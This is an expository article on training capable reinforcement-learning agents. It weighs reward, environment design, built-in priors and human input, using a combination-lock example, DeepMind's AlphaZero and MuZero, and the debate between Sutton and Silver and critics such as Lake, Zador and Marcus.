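# Reward, Environment, Prior Structure and Human Input in Training Capable Agents

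## What an agent learns from: reward, environment, prior structure and people

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Researchers have trained backgammon players, juggling robots and elevator controllers this way. It is now the standard tool for improving language models at mathematics and programming, according to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026).

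Trial and error alone can be too slow to be practical. Designers can speed up learning with a more informative reward, an easier or better-chosen environment, structure built into the learner, or help from people who demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. Researchers disagree about how much of each kind of help a capable agent needs, and about whether reward alone could produce one with a feasible amount of training.

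### The loop of action and reward

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, and changes its behaviour with experience. The environment is everything the agent acts on during training, including the rules that determine what each action does. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes a loop between the two. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The action changes the state of the environment, and the agent receives its next observation and a number called the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. This is the main difference from supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer.

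Agents built on language models follow the same loop. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, trained such agents on ALFWorld, a set of 3,827 simulated household tasks. The model reads a description of what is in front of it and writes a command. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it has completed the task and 0 otherwise.

The rule by which an agent chooses actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

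$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $T$ counts the steps that remain after that one. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after the twentieth action is worth only about 0.14 at the time of the first. Discounting can make learning easier because it shortens the agent's view, but somebody has to pick the number. In a nine-state test problem, Hessel and colleagues got the best results with values between 0.5 and 0.9 and worse ones on either side.

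An agent also has to explore by sometimes taking actions whose value it does not yet know. If it always takes the action that looks best so far, a few unlucky early samples can keep it from ever trying the right one again. Language models explore mostly by chance, since they draw each word fragment at random from a probability distribution, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains.

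Relying on chance works badly when the reward is sparse, meaning zero except on rare events such as finishing the task. For example, GRPO, a common training method for language models, has the model attempt a problem several times. It then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the update is zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* points out that the problems on which every attempt fails are often the ones the designers most want the model to learn.

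An agent's sample efficiency is how much experience it needs to reach a given level of performance. Kaelbling and colleagues compared algorithms on a maze with 3,277 positions. Q-learning, a basic algorithm, needed 531,000 steps. Prioritized sweeping, which builds a model of the maze as it goes and trains on that model, needed 28,000 steps but about twice the computation. *EfficientZero*, an essay on the Atari-playing agent of that name, reports that the agent later reached 116% of median human performance on 26 games after about two hours of play on each. The best earlier algorithm had reached about 41%.

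Prior structure, or inductive bias, is whatever designers fix before learning starts, such as the network's architecture, the features it receives, a search procedure or a rule. Hessel and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which stronger assumptions can speed up learning, while weaker ones can produce an algorithm that works on more problems. They add that the assumptions are "not free", because someone has to acquire the knowledge or tune the settings, often in earlier work that nobody counts.

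### A lock with twenty presses

Suppose a lock opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses, each on one of two buttons, and gives no feedback until the last press, when it opens or stays shut. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible codes, so random guessing takes that many attempts on average, or about four months at ten seconds an attempt. A guesser who keeps a list of failed codes can halve that time, but adding one more press to the sequence doubles it.

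Locks much like this one have been textbook examples for decades. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the "combination lock" at least as far back as the researchers Koenig and Simmons. It shows that when a simple learner faces such a lock, all its value estimates stay at zero until its first complete success, so it learns nothing from the failures before that. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), naive exploration of a lock with $H$ steps needs on the order of $2^H$ attempts.

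The textbook version is easier than the 20-press lock because a wrong press sends the agent to a visibly different state. An agent that keeps track of where it has been and deliberately tries new actions can therefore find the way through quickly. For a similar chain of $n$ states, Kaelbling and colleagues give about $2^n$ steps for random wandering and about $n^2$ for an explorer that assumes any untried action leads straight to the goal. With a silent lock, the agent can keep track only of failed codes, so help has to come from outside.

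**Reward.** How quickly the learner opens the lock depends on how much information it gets from each attempt. If it receives 1 after each correct press and 0 after each wrong one, a single pass reveals the whole code, because with two buttons a wrong press identifies the right one. The next attempt then opens the lock. If the learner receives only the total number of correct presses at the end of each attempt, it can still finish within 21 attempts by changing one press at a time and keeping the changes that raise the total.

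In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a simulated task, where training with a reward for the final result alone took over 12 million samples to produce one success. They then trained a small language model on artificial mathematics problems of adjustable length, and found that rewarding intermediate results instead of the final answer helped only on the long problems. When solutions took 8 steps, the model solved 68% of problems with the final-answer reward and 65% with the intermediate reward. When they took 24 steps, it solved 9% with the final-answer reward and still solved only 19% with the intermediate reward.

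**Environment.** The reward can stay the same while the learner's starting point changes. Someone makes the first 19 presses correctly, and the learner has to find only the last, which takes at most two attempts. Then someone makes the first 18, and the learner has to find one new press and repeat the one it knows. Twenty such stages take at most 40 attempts, or 30 on average. The learner makes at most 420 single presses in total, because each attempt requires more presses in later stages.

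Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, applied this to an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one good run and started the agent near its end. Whenever at least a fifth of the agent's attempts from that point matched the recorded score, they moved the start further back. The agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording and 41,098 for the best earlier result they list. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and the method worked much less well on the games Gravitar and Pitfall.

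Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where the "start" is the opening part of a correct solution. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) explain that if a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each right with probability $p$, a full attempt succeeds with probability $p^n$. Revealing all but the last step, then all but the last two, and so on, turns the task into $n$ searches that each succeed with probability of about $p$. They tested this method on a puzzle of 16 linked steps, where a random answer is right once in 65,536 times. A small model learned the puzzle in under 700 rounds of training. The same model, trained by imitation and then by ordinary reinforcement learning, never earned more than the small reward for writing its answer in the right format.

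Du and colleagues combined backward-moving starts with a finer way of assigning credit. Their smaller model completed 90.1% of the household tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO and 86.7% for the strongest rival method. The rival figures come from earlier papers, and some unknown part of the gain comes from the new credit rule.

**Prior structure.** Suppose the designer assumes that the code consists of runs of four equal presses. The learner then makes five choices instead of twenty, so it can try every code it considers possible within $2^5 = 32$ attempts. Agents for Atari games have long used a version of this assumption by repeating each chosen action a fixed number of times, which rules out many pointless jittering sequences.

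**People.** The fastest help is a demonstration, in which someone who knows the code opens the lock once and the learner copies the presses. Comparing attempts is slower but still useful. If a person can say which of two attempts came closer, the learner can change one press at a time and again needs at most 21 attempts.

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of existing, mostly human-made text before any trial and error, also belongs under this heading, although it works less directly, by raising $p$. If the chance of success at each press rises from one in two to nine in ten, the lock opens about once in eight attempts instead of once in a million, and a reward that comes only at the end is then enough to learn from. Amani and colleagues found a corresponding limit to their method of revealing partial solutions, which brought no benefit where pretraining had already covered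 most of the problem types.

### What the help costs

If the code does not come in runs of four, the structured learner never opens the lock. Only 32 of the 1,048,576 codes fit this assumption, so a code drawn at random has a one in 32,768 chance of fitting it. Hessel and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a small test where an agent had to walk around a ring and then stop at one particular place. When the designers fixed the number of times each action was repeated, the agent's success depended heavily on the number they picked. An agent that learned how long to hold each action did well.

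Every other form of help needs someone who knows the code or can set up the lock. A person or device that can recognise a correct press has to provide the reward after each press. Fu and colleagues needed a worked reference solution for each of their mathematics problems, and a second language model to judge how much of that solution each attempt had reached. Salimans and Chen needed a recorded run and a game they could restart from any moment, which few tasks outside a simulator allow.

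A learner that never succeeds cannot solve this problem by estimating its own rewards for progress. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small language model on a path-finding puzzle that it never solved. They tried two methods that credit each step according to how often continuations from that point succeed, but no continuation succeeded, so every step received zero credit. Training still failed when they gave one of the methods a stronger helper model that could solve the puzzle most of the time. They think the helper's approach was too different from the learner's. Mixing in easier puzzles worked without any change to the algorithm, but only some easier puzzles helped. After practicing on puzzles with five branches of five nodes, the model could solve puzzles with ten branches of ten. Practice on two branches of five taught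 it to check two branches and give up. The experiments cover one model and one artificial puzzle, so they don't show that the failed methods fail everywhere. But these methods give zero credit whenever no continuation succeeds, so a larger model would have the same problem on a puzzle that was hard enough.

A model that learns by copying demonstrations may not learn to solve other problems. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to imitate reference solutions written by another model, its success rate rose from 16% to 21% on the practice problems but fell from 51% to 10% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

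Partial solutions can also come from a model instead of a person. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes them from correct answers that the same base model had found in earlier sampling. The model still had to find those first correct answers, which would have taken about a million attempts on the lock.

There is also no fixed rate at which one kind of help replaces another. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared rewards of different density on a travel-planning task, along with a staged reward that started dense and became sparse. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that smaller models in this study benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards.

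### An old conclusion and four current views

Kaelbling and colleagues concluded in 1996 that learning from a blank slate would not scale to highly complex problems, and that agents would need biases "supplied by human programmers or teachers". They listed five: easier problems first (which they call shaping, though the word now more often refers to added rewards), rewards for local progress, imitation, the division of a task into parts, and built-in reflexes that keep a beginner out of trouble. The list includes all four kinds of help from the lock example. Their evidence was a handful of working systems, including disk-collecting robots whose batteries lasted less than 20 minutes, and the builders of every system had needed to add knowledge by hand. This is good evidence about what learning could do within a robot's working life in the 1990s. It doesn't show what happens when an agent can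 get a million times as much experience for the same effort, or when the added knowledge comes from a library of text instead of a programmer.

There are four competing views about that opening. The first is that reward and experience are enough if there is plenty of both. The second is that some structure must be in place from the start, because no practical amount of experience would supply it. The third is that an agent should learn from what humans have already written and done before it tries anything itself. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* argues that OpenAI's early agents mastered the video game Dota and robotic hands but were far from able to use a computer until language pretraining supplied the missing priors. The fourth is that effort should go into environments, because an agent can learn only what its tasks and starting points bring within reach. All four are compatible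 with the arithmetic of the lock. Their advocates disagree about whether trials or design take fewer resources, whether rewards for partial progress change what an agent ends up pursuing, whether skill gained in a simplified world carries over outside it, and whether hand-built parts that help early on limit a system later. They also disagree about how much of a language-model agent's ability came from its pretraining, and whether anyone can write down a reward that captures what people want.

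## The case for reward and experience alone

Richard Sutton and David Silver are the best-known defenders of the view that reward and experience are enough, given plenty of both. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Sutton won the Turing Award and that Silver is his former doctoral student. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind before leaving to start a company. Both claim that help from designers is useful early on but later hinders progress.

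### Sutton's lesson from the history of AI

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that as computation gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it overtake methods with human knowledge built in. He says most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding knowledge of the problem the obvious way to get better results. This works for a while, but computation becomes far cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical project. He adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale up. He names search and learning as the two techniques that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

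Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He concludes that designers should build in only the methods by which an agent finds things out, and leave out even simple ideas about space, objects and symmetry.

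These examples are good evidence that general methods overtake hand-written rules. They are weaker evidence for trial and error in particular, because the speech and vision systems learned from huge training sets rather than from reward. A language model pretrained on text fits Sutton's lesson about as well as a game-playing agent. Sutton also grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image, so even the successful vision systems had some built-in structure.

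Plentiful computation doesn't make blind guessing work either, as the lock in the previous section shows. Sutton's argument therefore holds only if methods can turn partial success into better attempts, and if partial success occurs often enough in the environment.

### What "Reward is enough" claims

Sutton's essay leaves open what an agent should be learning to do. Two years later, in *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that maximising reward is a sufficient goal, and that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving that goal in the agent's environment. For example, a squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. Perception, memory and social intelligence all help it avoid hunger, so they don't have to be set as separate goals.

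"Reward is Enough" argues that a simple reward will produce abilities that the reward doesn't specify, if the environment is rich enough. This is a stronger claim than the trivial one that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect very many, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and eventually run a company. Silver and his co-authors conclude that the choice of reward may matter much less than people think.

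"Reward Is Enough" also conjectures that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would in practice become generally intelligent. A reader could accept the paper's hypothesis as an explanation of why squirrels are clever and still doubt this conjecture, because evolution had shaped the squirrel's brain before any squirrel began to learn.

Silver and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They don't guarantee sample efficiency. They write that how quickly abilities appear will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the inductive biases, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The silent lock is one such environment. They also say that learning over long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback, so their claim doesn't cover an agent that receives a single reward at the end of a very long task.

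"Reward is enough" accepts that some knowledge has to come before experience. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it could learn about lions. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, and designers would supply it in machines. But an agent's needs also depend on whether it meets polar bears or lions, farms or hunts, goes blind or deaf. No agent can hold the knowledge for every possible life, so an agent with a richer and longer life has to learn more of it.

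The hypothesis also allows an agent to learn from people, since teachers, libraries and other agents are all part of the environment it can observe. The authors object to relying on a fixed record of what others did. For example, a large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. The authors treat the claim that rewards can express every goal as a separate hypothesis.

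### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The strongest evidence for this view is a series of four programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019, each with less human help than the last. The first played Go, in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found good rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so a strong program had to learn how to judge them.

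AlphaGo learned first from millions of moves by human experts and then from games against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 (*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017).

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Its designers also dropped hand-made features of the position, so the network's only inputs were the stones' current positions, their positions over the last few moves, and whose turn it was. Silver and his co-workers reported that it reached a superhuman level in a couple of days, after about five million games of self-play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who later co-wrote *Reward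 is enough*, who wrote that such systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

Without human moves to copy, the program had to produce its own training examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure, which AlphaZero shares with AlphaGo Zero in most respects. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have visited less often. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program picks its move from these and plays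 on until the game ends with a result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those from the search, which are usually better because they come from looking ahead. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better move probabilities to learn from.

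This procedure avoids the trouble with the lock in two ways. First, although the reward comes only at the end of a game, every position gets a target for its value and a target for its moves. Second, every game produces a win to reward, because one player wins at Go however badly both play. As the program improves, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay informative.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so the designers removed this step for all three games. They also stopped tuning the search for each game, except for the amount of random noise that encourages exploration. Each game still had its own network, trained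 from scratch.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose evaluation rules people had refined over many years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. The Go result is less conclusive, because DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer than three days.

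The short training times also understate how much experience the training involved. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The 44 million chess games would take about 5,000 years if played one after another at an hour each.

AlphaZero normally describes a chess move as a piece to pick up and a way to move it. When Silver and colleagues replaced this structure with a flat list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final strength was almost identical. This is what we would expect from Sutton's argument about prior structure, although changing the move encoding is only a small test of it.

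*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced **MuZero**, which searches with a learned model instead of the rules. AlphaZero's search had used the rules to work out which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero's model replaces the rules for all three. The first part of the model turns the program's observations into an internal state, which is an array of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the reward. The third predicts good moves and the likely outcome from any internal state. The search runs through these predicted states.

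To train the model, the researchers run it through five steps of a recorded game, using the actions that were played. They adjust it until its predictions match the moves the search preferred, the game's result and the rewards. The model's internal state doesn't have to resemble the board. MuZero still gets the legal moves for its current position from the game, but not for the positions it simulates.

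MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same algorithm also raised the record median score on 57 Atari games from 1,921% to 2,041%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Training took 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play. A variant that repeatedly re-analysed its old games reached a median of 731% with a hundredth of the frames, and EfficientZero, a later algorithm built on MuZero, used far fewer frames than that.

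### How much the games helped

The obvious objection is that these games suit trial and error unusually well. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could simulate the consequences of any move exactly. All four programs could play as many games as their designers could pay for, and could simply restart after a loss. A win is also an unambiguous reward. Few jobs that people want done have any of these properties. AlphaZero played about 1,400 chess games a second in training, while a robot learning to cook can practise only as fast as physical processes such as boiling water allow.

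MuZero is a good answer to the point about rules, since it planned well without a simulator inside its search. It doesn't answer the point about unlimited games, because it still learned from enormous numbers of them. It also scored 0 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is hard to find, although Salimans and Chen's agent had learned to play that game from one recorded human run. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games, including this one, but its designers had added rewards for reaching unfamiliar states.

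Silver and colleagues respond to the objection that agents need too much experience by arguing that an agent can learn from much more than the reward itself. It can learn to predict future rewards, build a model of its surroundings and watch other agents. The gains from re-analysing old games support this reply. They also argue that researchers who simplify a problem to make learning practical may only be avoiding difficulties that any broadly capable agent has to face. That is a reason to work on the unsimplified problem, but it isn't evidence that learning to solve it is practical.

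"Reward Is Enough" responds to the problem of ambiguous rewards by arguing that people can supply the reward when a goal is hard to define, and that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. This may well be right about ability, but an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles uses its abilities to collect pebbles. Somebody who wants something else still has to get the reward right.

Researchers also dispute whether the programs began from a blank slate. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero *tabula rasa*, and they list what it was given, including the rules and a network matched to the grid of the board. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts the tree search as built-in structure too. One of the MuZero experiments gives his view some support. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the system on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method and no search, it learned more slowly and ended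 with a much lower score.

### Streams of experience and a big world

By 2025 language models had become far more general than any game-playing program, mostly by learning from human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) acknowledges this but argues that the next advance will come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Human data contains only what people already know, and Silver and Sutton expect these agents to go beyond it. Slides from an earlier lecture by Sutton divide the longer history of experience in AI into four steps: researchers first accepted that agents have experience at all, then defined goals, the agent's state and finally knowledge in terms of experience.

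The 2025 essay proposes two main changes. First, an agent should have a continuing stream of experience instead of a series of short exchanges. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and learn from what happened after its advice. Second, rewards should come from measured consequences in the world, such as a heart rate or an exam result, and not from a person's opinion of an untried proposal. A rater who dislikes a written recipe will mark it down even if the cake would have been excellent, so an agent trained on such ratings has trouble discovering anything the raters would not have thought of. People can still take part by reporting how the cake tasted.

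Sutton and Khurram Javed give another reason for an agent never to stop learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much larger than any agent that the agent can't store the right response to every situation and has to use approximations. The best approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening there, so an agent that stops learning after training is stuck with approximations chosen for other circumstances. *Reward is enough* makes the same point with its example of polar bears and lions.

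This is also why they distrust simulators and synthetic data. A simulator contains only what its builders thought to include, and a program that generates training data is much smaller than the world. An agent may be big enough to master such a small world completely, and so succeed with methods that would fail outside it.

### Where Silver and Sutton stand now

Silver left DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reported that he was raising about $1 billion for it, and that he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. The company wants to build a system that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" on its own. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver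 puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that by September it was valued at $5 billion and had added six "cofounders". These reports cover money, staff and hardware, so the technical case for the company still rests on the game-playing programs. Sutton and Javed are pursuing their own version of the idea at Oak Lab.

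The two projects differ over simulation, which Silver's plan relies on and Sutton distrusts. The Decoder describes world models, the internal simulations an agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions, as central to the approach. Such a model is compatible with the big world hypothesis if the agent keeps correcting it against real events, as MuZero did with real games, but a simulator that replaces the world during training is not. However, simulation made AlphaZero's 44 million games practical, and an agent that learns only from the real world can gather experience only as fast as real events happen.

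## The case for building structure in

An agent that can gather experience only in real time has to learn a lot from each event. People and animals do this, and some researchers think they can because they start with a lot of structure already built in. On this view, designers should put less effort into adding trials and more into deciding what structure an agent starts with.

### Why every learner needs a bias

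The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no preference among possible rules can't generalise at all. Suppose mushrooms differ in three ways. The cap is red or brown, it is spotted or plain, and the stem has a ring or doesn't. Each of the eight kinds could be poisonous or safe, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. A laboratory tests six kinds and finds that three red ones are poisonous and three brown ones are safe. Four of the 256 rules fit these results. For each untested kind, two of the four rules make it poisonous and two make it safe, so a learner with no preference among the four has no basis for a guess.

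Now suppose the learner assumes that a single feature determines whether a mushroom is poisonous. Only six rules are possible before any test, and two or three well-chosen tests are enough to find the right one. If a red, spotted, ringed mushroom is poisonous, three rules remain. If a red, plain, ringless one is poisonous too, only "red means poisonous" remains, and the learner can classify the six untested kinds. If poison depends on colour and spots together, the learner will misclassify some of these.

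Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this, often called the no-free-lunch theorem. He compared learning algorithms by their errors on cases outside the training data, counting each answer as right or wrong. For any two algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many possible target rules. This holds even if one algorithm picks whichever method predicts held-out data best and the other picks whichever predicts it worst.

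The theorem gives equal weight to every possible rule, including the great majority that have no pattern, but the real world is more regular than that. Wolpert also found that some algorithms have a built-in advantage under other measures, such as squared error. So a learner needs some bias that suits its world, but the theorem doesn't establish how much, or whether designers have to supply it by hand. Sutton's general methods have biases too, so the dispute is about how specific the biases should be.

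### What people and animals start with

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued for building in quite specific kinds of structure. Their main example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, an early game-playing network from DeepMind, trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice. Improved versions eventually came close to the professional's score, but one of them had reached only 46% of it after 231 hours. Two of the researchers matched the professional's score after watching two minutes of expert play and practising for about 20 minutes.

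Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to what people already know. By the age of two months, infants expect objects to persist, to be solid and to move along smooth paths. This "intuitive physics" gives a new player a rough idea of how birds and ice floes will behave. Infants also expect other people to have goals. A player with this "intuitive psychology" can learn that birds are dangerous by watching an expert steer around them, without first dying in the game.

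People also build causal models, which represent what causes what, and can reuse them for new goals. Someone who understands Frostbite can aim for the lowest possible score or try to touch every ice floe exactly once. DQN learned which actions raise one score, so a new goal would require substantial retraining. Lake and colleagues had tested the value of causal structure on handwriting, with a program that represents each character as a sequence of pen strokes. The program matched people at recognising an unfamiliar character from a single example.

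They deliberately leave open whether the knowledge is innate or learned. This makes their evidence weaker support for building it in by hand, since an agent might get the same head start from pretraining. Later algorithms also narrowed the gap in practice. EfficientZero, whose median score across Atari games passed the human one after a similar amount of practice, had a learned model and a built-in search but no built-in concept of an object. (A median doesn't settle the comparison on Frostbite.)

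In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that much of what animals know is innate. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own. Zador describes learning as nested within evolution. Evolution selects brain wiring over many generations, and learning adjusts each brain within a lifetime. A network that starts from random weights has to do both jobs during training, which helps explain why it needs so much data.

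Evolution can't have written down the wiring in full, however. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with about $10^3$ connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes about $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. The full list would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The human genome holds about one gigabyte, roughly a millionth of what it would take to specify every connection in the brain. It must therefore encode rules for growing a brain, such as a rule that repeats one pattern of connections across a whole region. Zador thinks this "genomic bottleneck" is useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are likely to work in many situations.

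This argument favours compact wiring rules over long lists of facts, so it gives limited support to anyone who wants to program in detailed knowledge. It also gives some support to the other side, because Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which offspring are the reward. Reward therefore once produced the structure he admires, though it took quadrillions of lives. He also wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach the language or reasoning of a four-year-old. Language models have since made much of that claim outdated by learning from human text, without copying the brain's wiring.

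### A video game without familiar objects

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge by changing a game so that this knowledge no longer helped. In the original game, the player climbs ladders, fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. The only reward comes at the door. The researchers then made versions with different graphics or controls but the same layout and shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

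| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen turned sideways, so that things fall across it | About 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
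| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the enemy and fire for a ladder | 6.1 |
| Empty space filled in, and every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 |
| Objects drawn as blocks and hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden together | 20 |

Almost everyone who played the original game reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, so the pictures had helped people work out what to do. But two more general assumptions mattered most: that anything that stands out is worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. With all the clues hidden, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and many gave up. The researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing.

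The learning agents of the time could not solve this game, so Dubey and colleagues compared people and agents on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the original version and about 6,500 to finish a version redrawn to hide what the objects were. An agent with an added reward for curiosity needed about 4 million actions for either version, which is more than 1,000 times as many as people needed in the original but only about 600 times as many in the redrawn game. Standard reinforcement learning was still far from finishing after 10 million steps.

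The researchers then hid one kind of clue at a time from the agent. Hiding what objects were, which things were objects, or where the agent could walk and climb made no significant difference. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the average number of actions the agent needed. Dubey and colleagues think this is because the agent's network was convolutional, which builds in an assumption about visual similarity. These averages include only successful runs.

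The players were adults who had seen many ladders and probably many video games, so their times measure how much their knowledge helps but not where it came from. Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to acquire these ideas in roughly the order of their importance in the game. A basic concept of objects comes first, at around two months, and quick recognition of particular objects comes much later.

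They also found a case where prior knowledge hurt performance. In another game, a robot and a princess stood in an open space with invisible rewards scattered around. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### What AlphaZero was given

If people are far from being blank slates, it matters whether the system that provided the best evidence for blank-slate learning was a blank slate itself. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) divides the sources of intelligent behaviour into four parts: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in knowledge or ways of representing things, and only a minimal learning algorithm.

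Marcus then lists what DeepMind's Go and chess programs had before their first game: tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and convolutional layers with settings that suit Go. He adds that the designers presumably relied on human knowledge even when they dropped AlphaGo Zero's symmetry step for chess. He contrasts these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had no rules and no search, and infers that the extra structure accounts for part of the later programs' strength. This is plausible, but he had no test of the Atari player on Go, and only suspects that DeepMind had tried it and failed.

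MuZero has since done without some of the built-in structure Marcus listed. He had complained that DeepMind needed different machinery for board games and Atari games, and that its programs could not learn rules. Nearly two years later, MuZero handled both kinds of game with one algorithm and learned the consequences of moves. It kept the tree search, which Marcus considered the most important item on his list.

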